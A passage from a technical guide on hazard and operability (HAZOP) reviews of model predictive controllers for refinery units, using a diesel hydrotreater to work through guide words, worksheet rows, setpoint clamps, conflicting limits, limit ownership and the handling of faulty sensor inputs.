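In its standard, BSI says that a study always needs the viewpoints of the designer and the user. But the team in its sample worksheet for an electronic valve controller consists of a development engineer, a system engineer and a quality manager. None of them appears to represent the people who would operate the valve.

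### Dividing the controller into parts

The team works on one part at a time, and BSI recommends smaller parts where the system is complex or the hazard is high. The six parts used here for a predictive controller follow the information through one control cycle and out to the operator. The division and the examples are illustrative, but the guide words come from the standard.

| Part | What it should do | Examples of deviations |
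|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Bring in each reading and its status | NO: a reading stops. OTHER THAN: a thermometer reads 10 °C low |
| Calculations | Turn readings into averages and inferentials | PART OF: an average leaves out one thermometer |
| Model | Predict how far and how fast each CV will move | MORE: a bed responds twice as strongly as predicted. REVERSE: it responds in the opposite direction |
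| Target selection | Choose where the unit should settle | OTHER THAN: the program uses a wrong cost |
| Outputs | Send setpoints to the DCS loops | PART OF: only some of the setpoints take effect |
| Operator screen | Show what the controller is doing and why | LATE: the screen shows the loss of an MV several minutes afterwards |

The guide words often reveal quite specific faults. Take PART OF, applied to the weighted average temperature of 391.5 °C in the Izmit example. If the 400 °C reading, which covers 40% of the catalyst, drops out and the formula simply averages the rest, the result is

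$$\frac{0.25\times 380+0.35\times 390}{0.25+0.35}\approx 385.8\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

The controller would receive a temperature reading nearly 6 °C below the reactor's actual temperature, and might heat the reactor. The team has found a formula that needs a rule for rejecting faulty readings.

Applying the guide word MORE to the model leads to a different problem. Suppose a bed outlet is 3 °C too cold. It warms by 1.5 °C for each degree added at the inlet, but the model predicts only 0.75 °C. With no penalty on moves, the controller raises the inlet by 4 °C. The outlet warms by 6 °C and ends up 3 °C too hot. If the bed settles before the next move, the controller then lowers the inlet by 4 °C, and the unit swings back and forth even though no equipment has failed.

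REVERSE is probably the most useful guide word for a process model, because it prompts the team to look for gains with the wrong sign. The BSI standard marks it "Normally not relevant" in its table of meanings for programmable systems. That may be reasonable for data passing along a wire, but the entry needs correcting for predictive control.

Checking the sign of each gain is not quite enough, because two MVs with similar effects can mislead the controller even when every sign is right. Suppose two bed temperatures, A and B, respond to two MVs as follows:

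$$\Delta T_A=\Delta u_1+\Delta u_2,\qquad \Delta T_B=\Delta u_1+1.1\,\Delta u_2$$

To warm B by 1 °C without changing A, the controller should lower the first MV by 10 units and raise the second by 10. If the model has a gain of 0.95 instead of 1.1, all four gains are still positive, but the controller will raise the first MV by 20 units and lower the second by 20. A will stay the same and B will cool by 2 °C. Limits on move size would shrink these steps but not correct their direction. The team should therefore ask the control engineer which MVs have nearly proportional effects, and how the controller avoids using them to offset each other.

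Applying every guide word to every possible relation in the model would take far too long. The Mina Abdullah controller has 21 CVs and a combined total of 13 MVs and DVs, which gives 21 × 13 = 273 possible relations. Applying the standard's eleven guide words to each would produce 3,003 combinations. At two minutes each, that is 100 hours, or 25 half-day sessions. The NSW Department of Planning thinks a session should normally last no longer than half a day.

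Preparation can greatly reduce this. The process engineer and the control engineer can independently write down the expected sign of every gain before the meeting. The team then needs to discuss only the disagreements, the pairs of MVs with similar effects, and the gains that affect reactor temperatures. According to Primatech, the 2016 edition calls for the leader to choose the applicable combinations in advance. Primatech adds that the team should be free to suggest more, partly because American regulators expect members to take part in every stage of a study.

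### Working through the session

In BSI's routine, someone who knows the design first explains what the part should do. The team then asks the usual HAZOP questions about each of its elements, such as a single reading or gain.

The team can apply every guide word to one element before moving to the next, or take one guide word through all the elements. In principle, both orders should give the same results. For the gain matrix, taking one guide word at a time is probably easier, because people can go down a column asking only "Could this be reversed?" and keep the same physical picture in mind.

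The team should consider the consequences of each hazard before it considers the safeguards. BSI asks the team to record every hazard, whatever alarms or protection already exist. The NSW Department of Planning accepts that teams usually record only the items that need attention, but it wants them to record existing safeguards even when no action is needed, so that nobody later removes one without knowing its purpose. A fuller record seems worthwhile for a reactor's controller, since engineers may revise the model several times and will want to know which entries to review again.

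The following rows illustrate how the results might look for a diesel hydrotreater. They do not come from Mina Abdullah's HAZOP, and they assume the reactor has ordinary alarms and a separate high-temperature trip.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, OTHER THAN: a bed thermometer reads 10 °C low | The sensor drifts | The controller raises the inlet temperature and cuts the quench together | Other thermometers in the bed; the trip | Instrument engineer confirms that the trip does not use the same sensor |
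| Model, REVERSE: the gain from inlet temperature to bed outlet has the wrong sign | An engineer makes an error when entering the model | The controller heats a bed that it should cool, by more each cycle | Upper limit on the inlet temperature; alarm; trip | Process engineer signs for the direction of every reactor gain; control engineer confirms it with a small test move |
| Model, LATE: the sulphur reading responds 40 minutes later than predicted | Low feed rate slows the oil on its way to the analyser | The controller keeps adding heat after the diesel has met its limit | Upper limit on the inlet temperature; laboratory samples | Control engineer checks the delay at the lowest feed rate |
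| Target selection, OTHER THAN: the cost of heating has the wrong sign | A planner enters a cost as a profit | The inlet temperature settles at its upper limit and the catalyst ages faster | Bed temperature limit; no alarm | Control engineer works out the expected target by hand; a second person checks each price change |
| Outputs, PART OF: the quench loop ignores its new setpoint | An operator has disconnected the loop, but its status still reads "available" | The inlet temperature rises without the extra quench that the controller planned | Bed temperature alarm; trip | Instrument engineer tests that disconnecting the loop changes its status within one cycle |

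The row on the reversed gain omits the controller's own limit on bed temperature from the safeguards because the controller uses the faulty model to calculate how to stay within that limit. Only protection that does not use the model should count as a safeguard here, and the row gives three examples.

The wrong economic target is harder to notice. Suppose the diesel meets its sulphur limit at inlet temperatures of 344 °C or more, and the upper limit on the inlet is 350 °C. The target program minimises cost, so it sets the inlet to 344 °C if heating has a positive cost and to 350 °C if the cost is negative, unless another limit is reached first. If each degree at the inlet adds 1.5 °C at the bed outlet, the negative cost makes the outlet settle 9 °C hotter than necessary.

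In this case every sensor, valve and program is working, and the laboratory finds less sulphur in the diesel than the specification allows, so the operators may well conclude that the controller is doing an excellent job. But the catalyst is ageing faster and the margin before the temperature alarm is smaller, and it could take weeks for anyone to trace this to the wrong price. A hand calculation before start-up should catch the error in minutes, so it is a good action for a HAZOP team to recommend.

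After reviewing the individual parts, the team should look at the controller as a whole. According to Primatech, the 2016 edition calls for reopening a completed part if a change elsewhere affects it, and recommends a final "common sense check" with a checklist. For a predictive controller, this is a good time to follow a single fault through all six parts, or to ask what the operator would see if two faults from the worksheet happened together.

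### How sessions fail

A team can complete every column of a worksheet and still learn very little about the controller, most easily by treating it as a single item. The NSW Department of Planning provides minutes from a fictitious refinery's distillation unit that list "flow controller fault" and "level controller fault" among the causes. Those phrases may be adequate for a loop with one measurement and one valve, which can fail in only a few ways. "Predictive controller fault" covers everything from a failed server to a mistyped price, and no single safeguard or action could deal with them all.

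An absent control engineer often leads to the same result, because nobody else can explain how the controller works. In the fictitious refinery's review, the instrument engineer is the only part-time member but is assigned the first five recommendations in the minutes. When nobody in the room can say whether the controller would cut the quench, the team has to guess or leave the question as an action for later. A few such actions are normal, but if most questions about the model end that way, the leader should stop and arrange another session.

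Poorly led meetings also wear people out. Crawley describes early leaders who recited combinations of guide words and process quantities in a staccato manner, even when the combination was meaningless, until their teams expected to hear every one. Mental fatigue can set in within five minutes, and Crawley advises stopping as soon as it does, even halfway through a part. The gain matrix is probably the most tiring document in a control HAZOP, so it should come early in the day.

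The most serious mistake in a hazard review is to look only for things that break. The worksheet for BSI's electronic valve controller lists about a dozen possible causes for a valve that receives no charge, including a power cut, broken wires and faulty transistors. All of them are faults in the equipment or its power supply. A team that reviewed the hydrotreater this way would find the drifting thermometer, but might miss the slow analyser and the wrong economic target.

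### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, regard this as a fault in HAZOP itself, not just in how people use it. They argue that HAZOP, like most process safety methods, assumes that accidents result from chains of directly related failures. Companies can prevent such accidents by making components more reliable and adding barriers between the events, but components can also produce a dangerous state together when each works as specified.

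The main example is an accident at a batch reactor in England, which Trevor Kletz first described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser that removed the heat. Its designers had specified that if a fault appeared anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every output at its current value.

One day the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As specified, it sounded the alarm and kept all its controls where they were, which left the cooling water flowing at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. More reliable components would not have helped, because the software and the other components had worked as specified.

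Leveson and Stephanopoulos add that in most software-related accidents, the program likewise does what its engineers intended, but they were mistaken about what it should do. They criticise fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident, for including boxes labelled only "Software Fails". The same criticism applies to a HAZOP row labelled "predictive controller fault".

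The example is convincing, but a HAZOP could still have found the problem. A HAZOP starts with a deviation such as "less cooling water" and works backwards to causes as well as forwards to consequences. BSI contrasts this with failure mode and effects analysis, which begins with a failed component. The cause in a HAZOP worksheet does not have to be a failure, so a team could have written "computer holds the water flow after an unrelated alarm" in the cause column if someone had known about the rule and thought to ask when it might apply.

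The criticism is stronger when a hazard comes from the interaction between two parts of a system. The 2001 standard says that a HAZOP considers parts individually, and that serious hazards sometimes involve interactions between them. Teams can trace the effects of a deviation from one part to the next, but BSI notes that "in practice this is frequently not done". According to Primatech, the 2016 edition replaced that statement with an instruction to follow causes and consequences across the system. It still warns that a closely linked system may need a more rigorous analysis of events.

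Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, accept much of Leveson's case, including the view that safety is a property of a whole system. They aim to keep HAZOP and extend it to the plant, the people and the information flows between them. Keeping HAZOP seems better for predictive controllers, because refineries already have HAZOP worksheets, trained leaders and a legal duty to keep the analysis current. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), could still be useful for a controller that spans several units, where interactions are the main concern.

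The leader can extend the review simply by asking two questions about each deviation. The first is what could break and cause it, and the second is what could cause it with everything working as specified. The second question should cover unusual states of the plant, since the rule at the batch reactor was dangerous only for a short time after the catalyst was added. On a hydrotreater, these states include a change of feed, low flow, and periods when an operator has taken half of the MVs away from the controller. The team should examine the rules for what happens when the controller itself stops just as closely.

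The team also has to consider deviations that occur together. In *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026) show how a conventional study can underestimate them. Their HAZOP of the gates that release excess water from a dam identified 18 deviations across five control parameters, on the usual assumption that each has an independent cause. They then considered an attacker who could cause several at once, and found combinations that the conventional safeguards would not detect. A predictive controller can also cause several deviations at once without an attacker, as the row on the drifting thermometer shows.

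The team can start from the possible errors, because the 59,048 combinations of movements at Mina Abdullah are too many to study. The controller has 21 CVs and 3 DVs, so 24 readings might be wrong. For each one, the control engineer can use the gain matrix, or preferably a simulation of the controller, to show which setpoints would move and in which direction. The process engineer can then judge whether the combined movement is dangerous. The 24 cases might take one or two sessions, and they would cover many of the shared errors that a study of separate setpoints misses.

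*Model Predictive Control with Safety Constraint Embedded in Hazard and Operability Study* (Marques and Alvarez, 2023) responds to the control-based view of safety by giving a predictive controller constraints from a HAZOP. These constraints could help the controller avoid a dangerous combination of conditions before an alarm or a trip has to act. But they normally depend on the same model and readings as the rest of the controller, so a reversed gain or a drifting thermometer could defeat them. The team should record them as an improvement in control and still look for a safeguard outside the controller.

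## Checking limits and clamps

A reactor temperature can have half a dozen limits at once. Some restrict the values the predictive controller can request, some warn the operator, and the outermost shuts the unit down. A review team has to check more than the numbers, because a limit gives little protection if the wrong person can change it or nothing enforces it.

### From the target to the trip

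The table lists the upper limits for one catalyst bed in a hydrotreater, from innermost to outermost. The values are illustrative. The oil currently enters the bed at 344 °C and leaves it at 370 °C.

| Limit | Value | Who may change it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | Inlet 345 °C | The controller, every cycle | Nothing; it is a choice within the limits |
| Operator limit | Inlet 347 °C | The operator on shift | The predictive controller |
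| Engineer limit | Inlet 349 °C | The control engineer | The predictive controller, which blocks wider entries by the operator |
| DCS clamp | Inlet 350 °C | The DCS engineer, through an MOC | The DCS loop |
| Alarm | Bed 383 °C | Process engineers, through an MOC | Nothing automatic; an operator has to respond |
| Safe operating limit | Bed 395 °C | Process and equipment specialists, through an MOC | The trip |
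| Trip | Bed 395 °C | The SIS engineer, through an MOC | The SIS |

The third column is an inference from what each limit does, and companies will divide the authority differently. *Operational Limits*, a guide from the control-system supplier Emerson, notes that one variable may have several limits at once, which typically have different owners and apply under different conditions.

The operator and engineer limits are settings in the predictive controller's own software, so loading the wrong configuration can make both wrong. The clamp is unaffected because it is set in the DCS loop that receives the setpoint. Rockwell Automation's *PPID clamping, rate of change, and scaling limits* shows how an engineer sets a clamp in that company's system, by entering an upper and a lower setpoint limit in the loop's settings. The same screen has a "CV limit", but CV there does not stand for controlled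 variable, so a team comparing these documents with the predictive controller's should check what the letters mean in each.

An engineer can clamp the inlet setpoint, which the controller sends, but not the bed's outlet temperature, which results from the inlet temperature, the quench, the feed and the state of the catalyst. The controller has its own upper limit for the bed, 380 °C in this example, but CV limits are usually soft. The clamp therefore protects the bed only indirectly, and how well depends on how strongly the outlet temperature responds to the inlet temperature.

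HSE places trips at the safe operating limits, so the limit and the trip share a value. The limit is a documented judgement of what the plant can withstand, and the trip is the equipment that acts on it. A cautious designer might set the trip a few degrees lower, since a bed can keep heating for a while after the trip activates.

Emerson calls the range between the alarm and the trip the safety margin, which here is 12 °C. A predictive controller can create pressure to reduce this margin even if the bed temperature never stays within it for long. If the controller holds the bed at 380 °C, ordinary swings of 3 °C will keep setting off the alarm at 383 °C, and the easy fix is to raise the alarm setting. Raising it to 389 °C would make the alarm go off less often but would halve the margin to 6 °C. Lowering the controller's limit for the bed would also stop the nuisance alarms and would keep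 the full margin, but it would lose some production.

Engineers can also introduce errors when they copy limits from one document to another. Plants often put several kinds of limit into one table in their operating procedures, and according to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, a badly designed table can leave readers unsure whether a value is a safe limit, an operating limit or an alarm point. This may do little harm under manual control, but a predictive controller follows its limits closely even as they move, as Control Global explains, so the unit may end up running at whatever number an engineer enters. If that number is the 395 °C from the table above, the controller could hold the bed at its trip point.

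Even a correct limit may be unsuitable for continuous operation. The magazine Chemical Engineering describes integrity operating windows, which set how far process conditions may vary before equipment begins to suffer damage. API RP 584 sorts them into critical, standard and informational limits. A controller that holds a bed at 379 °C all year exposes the reactor wall to far more heat than an operator who lets the bed reach that temperature for an hour each month. For each limit, the team should ask the equipment specialists whether the unit can run at that limit indefinitely.

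### Limits on the size and speed of moves

A predictive controller also needs limits on how fast it may change each setpoint. Siemens' *Configuration of the MPC10x10 for Tennessee Eastman Benchmark Process* (2014) explains how to set up its predictive controller on a simulated chemical plant that many control engineers use for tests. The steps before first switching on the controller include checking the high and low limits of every controlled and manipulated variable and, optionally, limiting how far each manipulated variable may move in one step.

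Siemens' software takes that last limit in units per second and by default shows two decimal places. The controller in the example runs only once every 1,640 seconds because the simulated plant is so slow, so a limit of 1 °C per cycle would be about 0.0006 °C per second, which the screen would show as 0.00. More dangerously, an engineer who means 0.5 °C a minute might type 0.5 into the per-second field and permit 30 °C a minute, which is hardly a limit at all. The product also keeps separate MV limits for manual and automatic operation, so a reviewer has to check both sets.

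A speed limit gives people time to react but does not restrict the total change. At 0.5 °C a minute, a controller with a reversed gain could raise the inlet by 30 °C in an hour. A clamp 6 °C above the starting point would stop the rise after 12 minutes. Without a speed limit, the clamp would allow the whole 6 °C change in one cycle, so both limits are necessary.

For the first switch from manual to automatic, Siemens suggests that a very cautious engineer could temporarily set each MV's limits to a narrow band around its present value.

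### What a clamp guarantees

The team can calculate how much protection a clamp gives. If the bed is at $T_0$, the clamp allows the inlet to rise by $\Delta u_{\max}$, and each degree at the inlet raises the outlet by $K$ degrees, then the highest temperature that the bed can reach is

$$T_{\max}=T_0+K\,\Delta u_{\max}$$

In the illustrative example, the bed is at 370 °C, its limit in the controller is 380 °C, $K$ is 1.5 and the clamp is 6 °C above the present inlet temperature:

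$$370+1.5\times 6=379\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

The inlet can therefore add at most 9 °C to the bed, even if there are other errors, such as a model with the wrong sign, a wrong price entered by a planner, or a bed thermometer that reads low. These errors don't change the maximum because $K$ is the response of the real bed and doesn't depend on the controller's model.

For the same reason, the clamp fails if the team has underestimated the real bed's gain by too much. If the true gain is 2.5, the same clamp allows a rise of 15 °C, and the bed reaches 385 °C, which is 5 °C above its limit and 2 °C above the alarm. The clamp keeps the bed within its 380 °C limit only if the gain is no more than 10/6, or about 1.67, just 11% above the estimate. It is safer to calculate the clamp from the largest gain that the process engineer considers plausible. If that gain is 2.5, the clamp should be 10/2.5 = 4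 °C above the present inlet temperature.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else heats the bed. If a feed change adds 5 °C, the original clamp allows 370 + 5 + 9 = 384 °C even at the expected gain. The clamp limits only the setpoint, so it relies on the inlet loop to hold the actual temperature at the setpoint, which the loop cannot do if its temperature reading is wrong.

The Mina Abdullah specification states that its limits came from design data and had yet to be checked against plant experience, so any clamp calculated at that stage is provisional. The review should name the person who will repeat the calculation once plant tests have measured the gains. Otherwise, a design estimate could easily stay in the DCS for years.

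Clamps on a hydrotreater also have to change with the age of the catalyst. At a given inlet temperature, old catalyst releases less heat than fresh catalyst, so engineers can justify a higher clamp near the end of a run. That higher clamp becomes dangerous if nobody lowers it when the company loads fresh catalyst. If it had been raised to 365 °C, the controller could take the inlet 21 °C above the original 344 °C, enough to heat the bed by 31.5 °C at a gain of 1.5. The checklist for every catalyst change should include resetting the clamps.

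A clamp can cause trouble if the predictive controller does not account for it. When online optimisation is switched off in Siemens' software, for example, the controller calculates its moves without regard to the MV limits, then cuts any value that exceeds a limit back to that limit. Every setpoint stays within range, but the combination is no longer the best one. The software does the same whenever the optimisation finds no solution, and Siemens regards short gaps in the optimisation as harmless if the overall response is good enough.

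A DCS clamp cuts off moves in the same way. Suppose a controller has to warm an upper bed by 3 °C without warming the bed below it. It calculates a 2 °C rise in inlet temperature, which would warm both beds by 3 °C, and enough extra quench between them to cool the lower bed by 3 °C. If a clamp on the quench flow allows only a third of the increase, the lower bed warms by 2 °C. A controller that included the quench limit in its calculation would have raised the inlet temperature less.

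The usual remedy is to set the engineer limit slightly inside the clamp, as in the table, so that the controller normally stops before reaching the clamp. The DCS should also report when a setpoint has reached its clamp, so that the controller can treat the setpoint like a fully open valve and stop trying to move it further in that direction.

The clamp on every MV is worth testing, and the test is simple. During a shutdown, an engineer can send an inlet setpoint of 352 °C through the controller's connection and confirm that the loop accepts no more than 350 °C. The value on a settings screen is weaker evidence, because some clamps may apply only to setpoints an operator types in.

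### Clamps in combination

A clamp calculation for one setpoint assumes that the others stay where they are. The Mina Abdullah controller has ten MVs, and if each is at either its upper or its lower clamp, there are

$$2^{10}=1{,}024$$

corner cases. Here are illustrative effects of three setpoints on the same bed, again starting from 370 °C:

| Setpoint at its clamp | Rise in bed outlet | Bed outlet |
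|---|---|---|
| Inlet temperature, highest | 9 °C | 379 °C |
| Quench flow, lowest | 5 °C | 375 °C |
| Recycled hydrogen flow, lowest | 3 °C | 373 °C |
| All three together | 17 °C | 387 °C |

Each setpoint alone leaves the bed below its limit of 380 °C, but together they take it 7 °C over.

The team doesn't have to work through 1,024 cases to find such corners. If the effects simply add, the largest rise in any CV is

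$$\Delta T_{\max}=\sum_i |K_i|\,r_i$$

where $K_i$ is the CV's response to MV number $i$, and $r_i$ is the distance from that MV's present value to the clamp that heats the bed. One such sum gives the highest value of a CV and another gives the lowest. The 21 CVs at Mina Abdullah would need 42 sums, which a spreadsheet can do at once. The team can then concentrate on the CVs whose sums pass a limit.

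This shortcut assumes straight-line responses, but a hotter bed reacts faster, so three heating effects together may raise the temperature by more than the sum of their separate effects. Using the largest plausible gains covers some of this error. For a reactor, the process engineer should probably also run the worst corner through a nonlinear simulation.

If a corner is unsafe, the team could tighten every clamp in proportion. In the example, only 10 of the 17 °C are acceptable, so each range would shrink to 59% of its width, and the inlet clamp would fall from 6 °C to about 3.5 °C. This is safe but gives up much of the benefit the company paid for. Alternatively, the DCS could calculate the combined effect and hold the inlet setpoint down when the total approaches 10 °C. The controller would keep its full range on any one setpoint, but the added calculation would need its own review. The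 team could also accept the corner because the alarm and the trip cover it, but the worksheet should then record that the clamps don't protect against it.

A controller that chooses its targets with a linear program will tend to operate at the corners of the permitted region, because the best solution always lies at a corner, as Qin and Badgwell explain. In *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012), Richard McCormick of the systems integrator Mick Automation similarly describes the purpose of advanced control as pushing the process against several constraints "simultaneously and continuously". A controller may spend a whole winter in a corner that an operator might never see in a career.

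Both CV and MV limits define the corners of the linear program, so a controller with a good model should stop at the limit on bed temperature before all three setpoints reach their clamps. The team should still calculate the worst corner without counting on that limit, because the controller relies on its model to enforce it.

Testing cannot replace the calculation. With ten MVs and 21 CVs, a corner is a point where ten of the 31 variables are at a high or low limit, and there are up to

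$$\binom{31}{10}\times 2^{10}\approx 4.5\times 10^{10}$$

such combinations. Most are physically impossible or break some other limit, but the number that remains is still far beyond any test programme. Qin and Badgwell say that even thorough simulation usually cannot exhaust all the possible scenarios. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, make the same point about the two or three weeks that engineers typically spend commissioning a controller on the plant, and add that some sets of limits appear only at certain times of year. A controller switched on in spring may have to wait for the hottest week of summer before its cooling valves are fully open.

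Darby and colleagues also warn that errors in the model's gains can lead the optimiser to exploit "fictitious degrees of freedom", meaning freedom to move that the plant does not have. The pair of nearly proportional MVs in the control HAZOP is a case of this. Clamps of 6 units on each would shrink the two opposite moves from 20 units to 6, and the unwanted cooling of bed B from 2 °C to 0.6 °C:

$$6-1.1\times 6=-0.6\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

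Two setpoints that sit at opposite clamps for no obvious reason are a useful sign of this fault.

### When limits conflict

Sometimes no permitted set of moves can satisfy every CV limit, for instance when operators have disconnected several loops. The MV limits remain hard constraints, so the controller has to relax one or more CV limits. Settings that engineers chose, perhaps years earlier, determine which ones.

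Suppose the hydrotreater receives a more reactive feed with more sulphur. The inlet is at 340 °C and the bed outlet at 374 °C, and the diesel contains 19 parts per million (ppm) of sulphur against a limit of 10 ppm. Each extra degree at the inlet raises the bed outlet by 1.5 °C and removes 1.5 ppm of sulphur, and the controller cannot adjust any other MV. It must raise the inlet by 6 °C to meet the sulphur limit, but can raise it by no more than 4 °C if it is to keep the bed outlet at or below 380 °C.

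With soft limits, the controller chooses the rise $u$ that makes the total penalty smallest:

$$q_T\left[1.5\,(u-4)\right]^2+q_S\left[1.5\,(6-u)\right]^2$$

Here $q_T$ and $q_S$ are the weights on breaking the temperature and sulphur limits. With a ranking, the controller satisfies the more important limit first and does what it can for the other. The results are quite different:

| How engineers set the priorities | Inlet raised by | Bed outlet | Sulphur |
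|---|---|---|---|
| Bed temperature ranks first | 4.0 °C | 380.0 °C | 13.0 ppm |
| Weights of 4 to 1 for the bed | 4.4 °C | 380.6 °C | 12.4 ppm |
| Equal weights | 5.0 °C | 381.5 °C | 11.5 ppm |
| Weights of 4 to 1 for sulphur | 5.6 °C | 382.4 °C | 10.6 ppm |
| Sulphur ranks first | 6.0 °C | 383.0 °C | 10.0 ppm |

With weights alone, the controller breaks both limits to some extent, whichever weight is larger. Qin and Badgwell regard this as a weakness of soft limits, since some limits matter much more than others. They describe products that give up the less important limits completely. AspenTech's DMC-plus, for example, ranked controlled variables so that it would never sacrifice one to improve a lower-ranked one.

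A ranking makes the outcome easier to predict, but it also makes a wrong entry more serious. In the bottom row of the table, the controller holds the bed at its alarm temperature to make saleable diesel. All the equipment is working and the model is accurate, but somebody ranked meeting the product specification above protecting the reactor.

Qin and Badgwell's survey also names four products that allowed soft CV limits when choosing steady targets. Honeywell's controller, which is used at Mina Abdullah, is not among them. After a large disturbance, the other products could have no valid target unless engineers took other precautions. A review team should ask what the present version of Honeywell's controller does in that situation and watch it happen in a simulation.

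An engineer can set the wrong priorities by copying weights from a different process. In Siemens' example, the engineer gives the five CVs weights of 4:1:1:1:2, with production rate highest and product composition second. Someone who copied that pattern to a hydrotreater might give bed temperature a weight of 1. The weights make sense in the original because reactor temperature and pressure are MVs there, not CVs. The controller must keep them in narrow bands for safety, and a production target cannot override a hard limit. Where the basic loops can control a dangerous quantity directly, making it an MV with a narrow range seems better than giving it a large weight.

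Changing a variable's units can also change the effect of its weight. If an engineer changes the sulphur reading from ppm to per cent, an excess of 3 ppm becomes 0.0003%. The number is 10,000 times smaller and its square 100 million times smaller, so unless the software rescales its variables, sulphur has almost no effect on the calculation. The same change to a safety-related CV would remove its protection in the controller without altering any limit on the operator's screen.

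In this short check, the team marks every CV whose limit protects people or equipment, then confirms that each one outranks every CV that concerns quality, throughput or cost. If the controller uses only weights, the control engineer can calculate a few conflicts like the one above and show the team how far each CV would go past its limit. Two safety-related limits can also conflict, such as a maximum bed temperature and a maximum pressure. No general rule settles that case, so the process engineer has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

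### Who may change the limits

Operators can later change limits that were right at the review. Boder, in *Switching off*, describes an oil refinery where operators had switched off a large optimiser for quite a while. The optimiser coordinated predictive controllers on several distillation units and a fluidised catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Over time, the operators had narrowed most of the high and low limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of the limits on controlled variables. Nearly every controller was up against a limit, so the optimiser had nothing left to adjust.

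Boder, who runs an advanced control consultancy, calls this the most common problem with such controllers in both petrochemical plants and refineries. The claim is based on one consultant's 39 years in the field and includes no count of sites.

Boder is concerned with lost profit, but narrow ranges can also affect safety. They limit the harm a controller can do, but they can also prevent it from correcting a dangerous condition. Suppose the bed rises to 384 °C, 4 °C above its limit. At a gain of 1.5, the controller needs to lower the inlet temperature by about 2.7 °C. If an operator has set the lower limit only 1 °C below the present inlet temperature, the bed cools by just 1.5 °C and stays above its limit, at 382.5 °C.

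The upper and lower limits of a setpoint should therefore be considered separately. For the inlet temperature, the upper limit should be tight and the lower one loose enough to let the temperature be reduced sufficiently. For a quench flow, the reverse applies.

Boder describes two policies on who may change limits. Most plants give operators as much freedom as possible, letting them change CV and MV limits and take non-critical variables out of the controller. A few lock some limits, so operators can only switch the controller on or off and change the limits they need to run the unit. Locking prevents the gradual narrowing of limits. It also forces operators who dislike what the controller is doing to switch it off, which alerts engineers to the problem. But Boder thinks locking gives good operators less scope to think about the limits and use them creatively.

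For a hazardous reactor, a mixture of the two seems best. Operators could lower the upper limit on an inlet temperature at any time, because in an emergency they should not need permission to make the unit safer. Only an engineer could raise it beyond the engineer limit or remove the range that the controller needs for cooling. This is an inference from the bed example, and Boder does not propose it.

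The operators can also help find limits that the engineers forgot. Boder recommends interviewing several of them during the design about how they run the unit by hand, which variables they watch, and what they do when one approaches its limit. A missing limit is worse than one with a low priority, because the controller gives it no weight.

### Limits taken from a HAZOP

The limits described so far came from operating practice and equipment design, but Marques and Alvarez took one from a HAZOP. They worked with a simulated 3,000-litre reactor that turns styrene into polystyrene, a reaction that releases heat and can run away. The predictive controller had two MVs, the flow of initiator (the chemical that starts the reaction) and the flow of cooling fluid through the reactor's jacket. Its two CVs were the reactor temperature and the product's viscosity.

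They began with three HAZOP deviations: hotter feed, more concentrated initiator and warmer cooling fluid. Simulations without the predictive controller showed that each could raise the reactor temperature. From these results they wrote a safety index that the plant had to keep at or below 320:

$$S=200\left(\frac{T}{323.5}\right)^2+100\left(\frac{T_C}{305.2}\right)^2+25\left(\frac{\eta}{3.89}\right)^2\le 320$$

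$T$ is the reactor temperature and $T_C$ the jacket temperature, both in kelvin, and $\eta$ is the viscosity. The number under each variable is its normal value. Marques and Alvarez put the constraint in the economic optimiser, which sits above the predictive controller and runs about once an hour. They chose the weights and the threshold empirically.

They then repeated the deviations with the whole control system running. When the feed temperature rose from 330 to 334 K, the reactor reached about 331.5 K without the controller and 321 K with it. When the cooling fluid warmed from 295 to 301 K, the reactor reached about 331 K without the controller and 323.5 K with it. With more concentrated initiator, the controlled reactor warmed only from 321.4 to 322.5 K.

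These results do not show how much the safety constraint contributed. They compare a reactor with no predictive controller to one with both a predictive controller and the constraint, and an ordinary predictive controller alone would probably have prevented much of the rise. A third run, with the same controller but no constraint, would have separated the two effects.

The constraint also changes normal operation. At the original operating point each ratio equals 1, so the index is 200 + 100 + 25 = 325. This is already above the threshold, so the optimiser must find a new operating point before anything has gone wrong. In the initiator test, the reactor was already about 2 K below its original temperature when the deviation began, so part of the improvement came from a cooler start. Running cooler may be a good safety measure, but a company would want to know that the constraint adds this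 cost to normal operation.

More awkwardly, a lower viscosity reduces the index, even though the HAZOP found that viscosity falls as the reactor heats up. If the reactor warmed from 323.5 to 331.5 K, the temperature term would rise by 10. If the viscosity fell by about 10% at the same time, its term would drop by nearly 5, cancelling almost half of the warning. A HAZOP team that reviewed the formula term by term with the guide word REVERSE would have a good chance of noticing this.

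A better-designed constraint of this kind could cover the combined heating of 17 °C in the earlier example. But an optimiser that runs once an hour can only choose a safer operating point. If a bed starts to run away ten minutes after the last calculation, protection depends on the clamps, the alarm and the trip.

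## Checking how the controller treats bad inputs

A clamp limits the damage from a wrong reading, but the controller keeps acting on that reading every minute until something rejects it. For each input, the review team has to find out how the system would detect a fault and which value the controller would use afterwards.

### Which faults the system can notice

Instruments go wrong for mundane reasons. AIChE's examples include fouled thermowells (the tubes that protect temperature sensors), plugged tubing on pressure transmitters, and badly calibrated level gauges that stay at 20% while the real level keeps falling. *Data-Based, Fault-Tolerant Model Predictive Control of a Complex Industrial Dearomatization Process* (Kettunen and Jämsä-Jounela, 2011) lists complete failure, a constant offset, drift and loss of precision as the most typical sensor faults. Grouping faults by how easily the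 plant's computers can detect them is more useful for a hazard review, because a substitution rule takes effect only after a fault is detected.

| Bad input | Example | Test that could find it | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged faulty | A wire breaks and the input card marks the reading bad | Status flag | Faults that the instrument cannot diagnose |
| Out of range | A bed reading jumps to 600 °C | Validity range; rate of change | Wrong values inside the range |
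| Frozen | A bed reading stays at exactly 370.0 °C | Count of identical readings | Short freezes |
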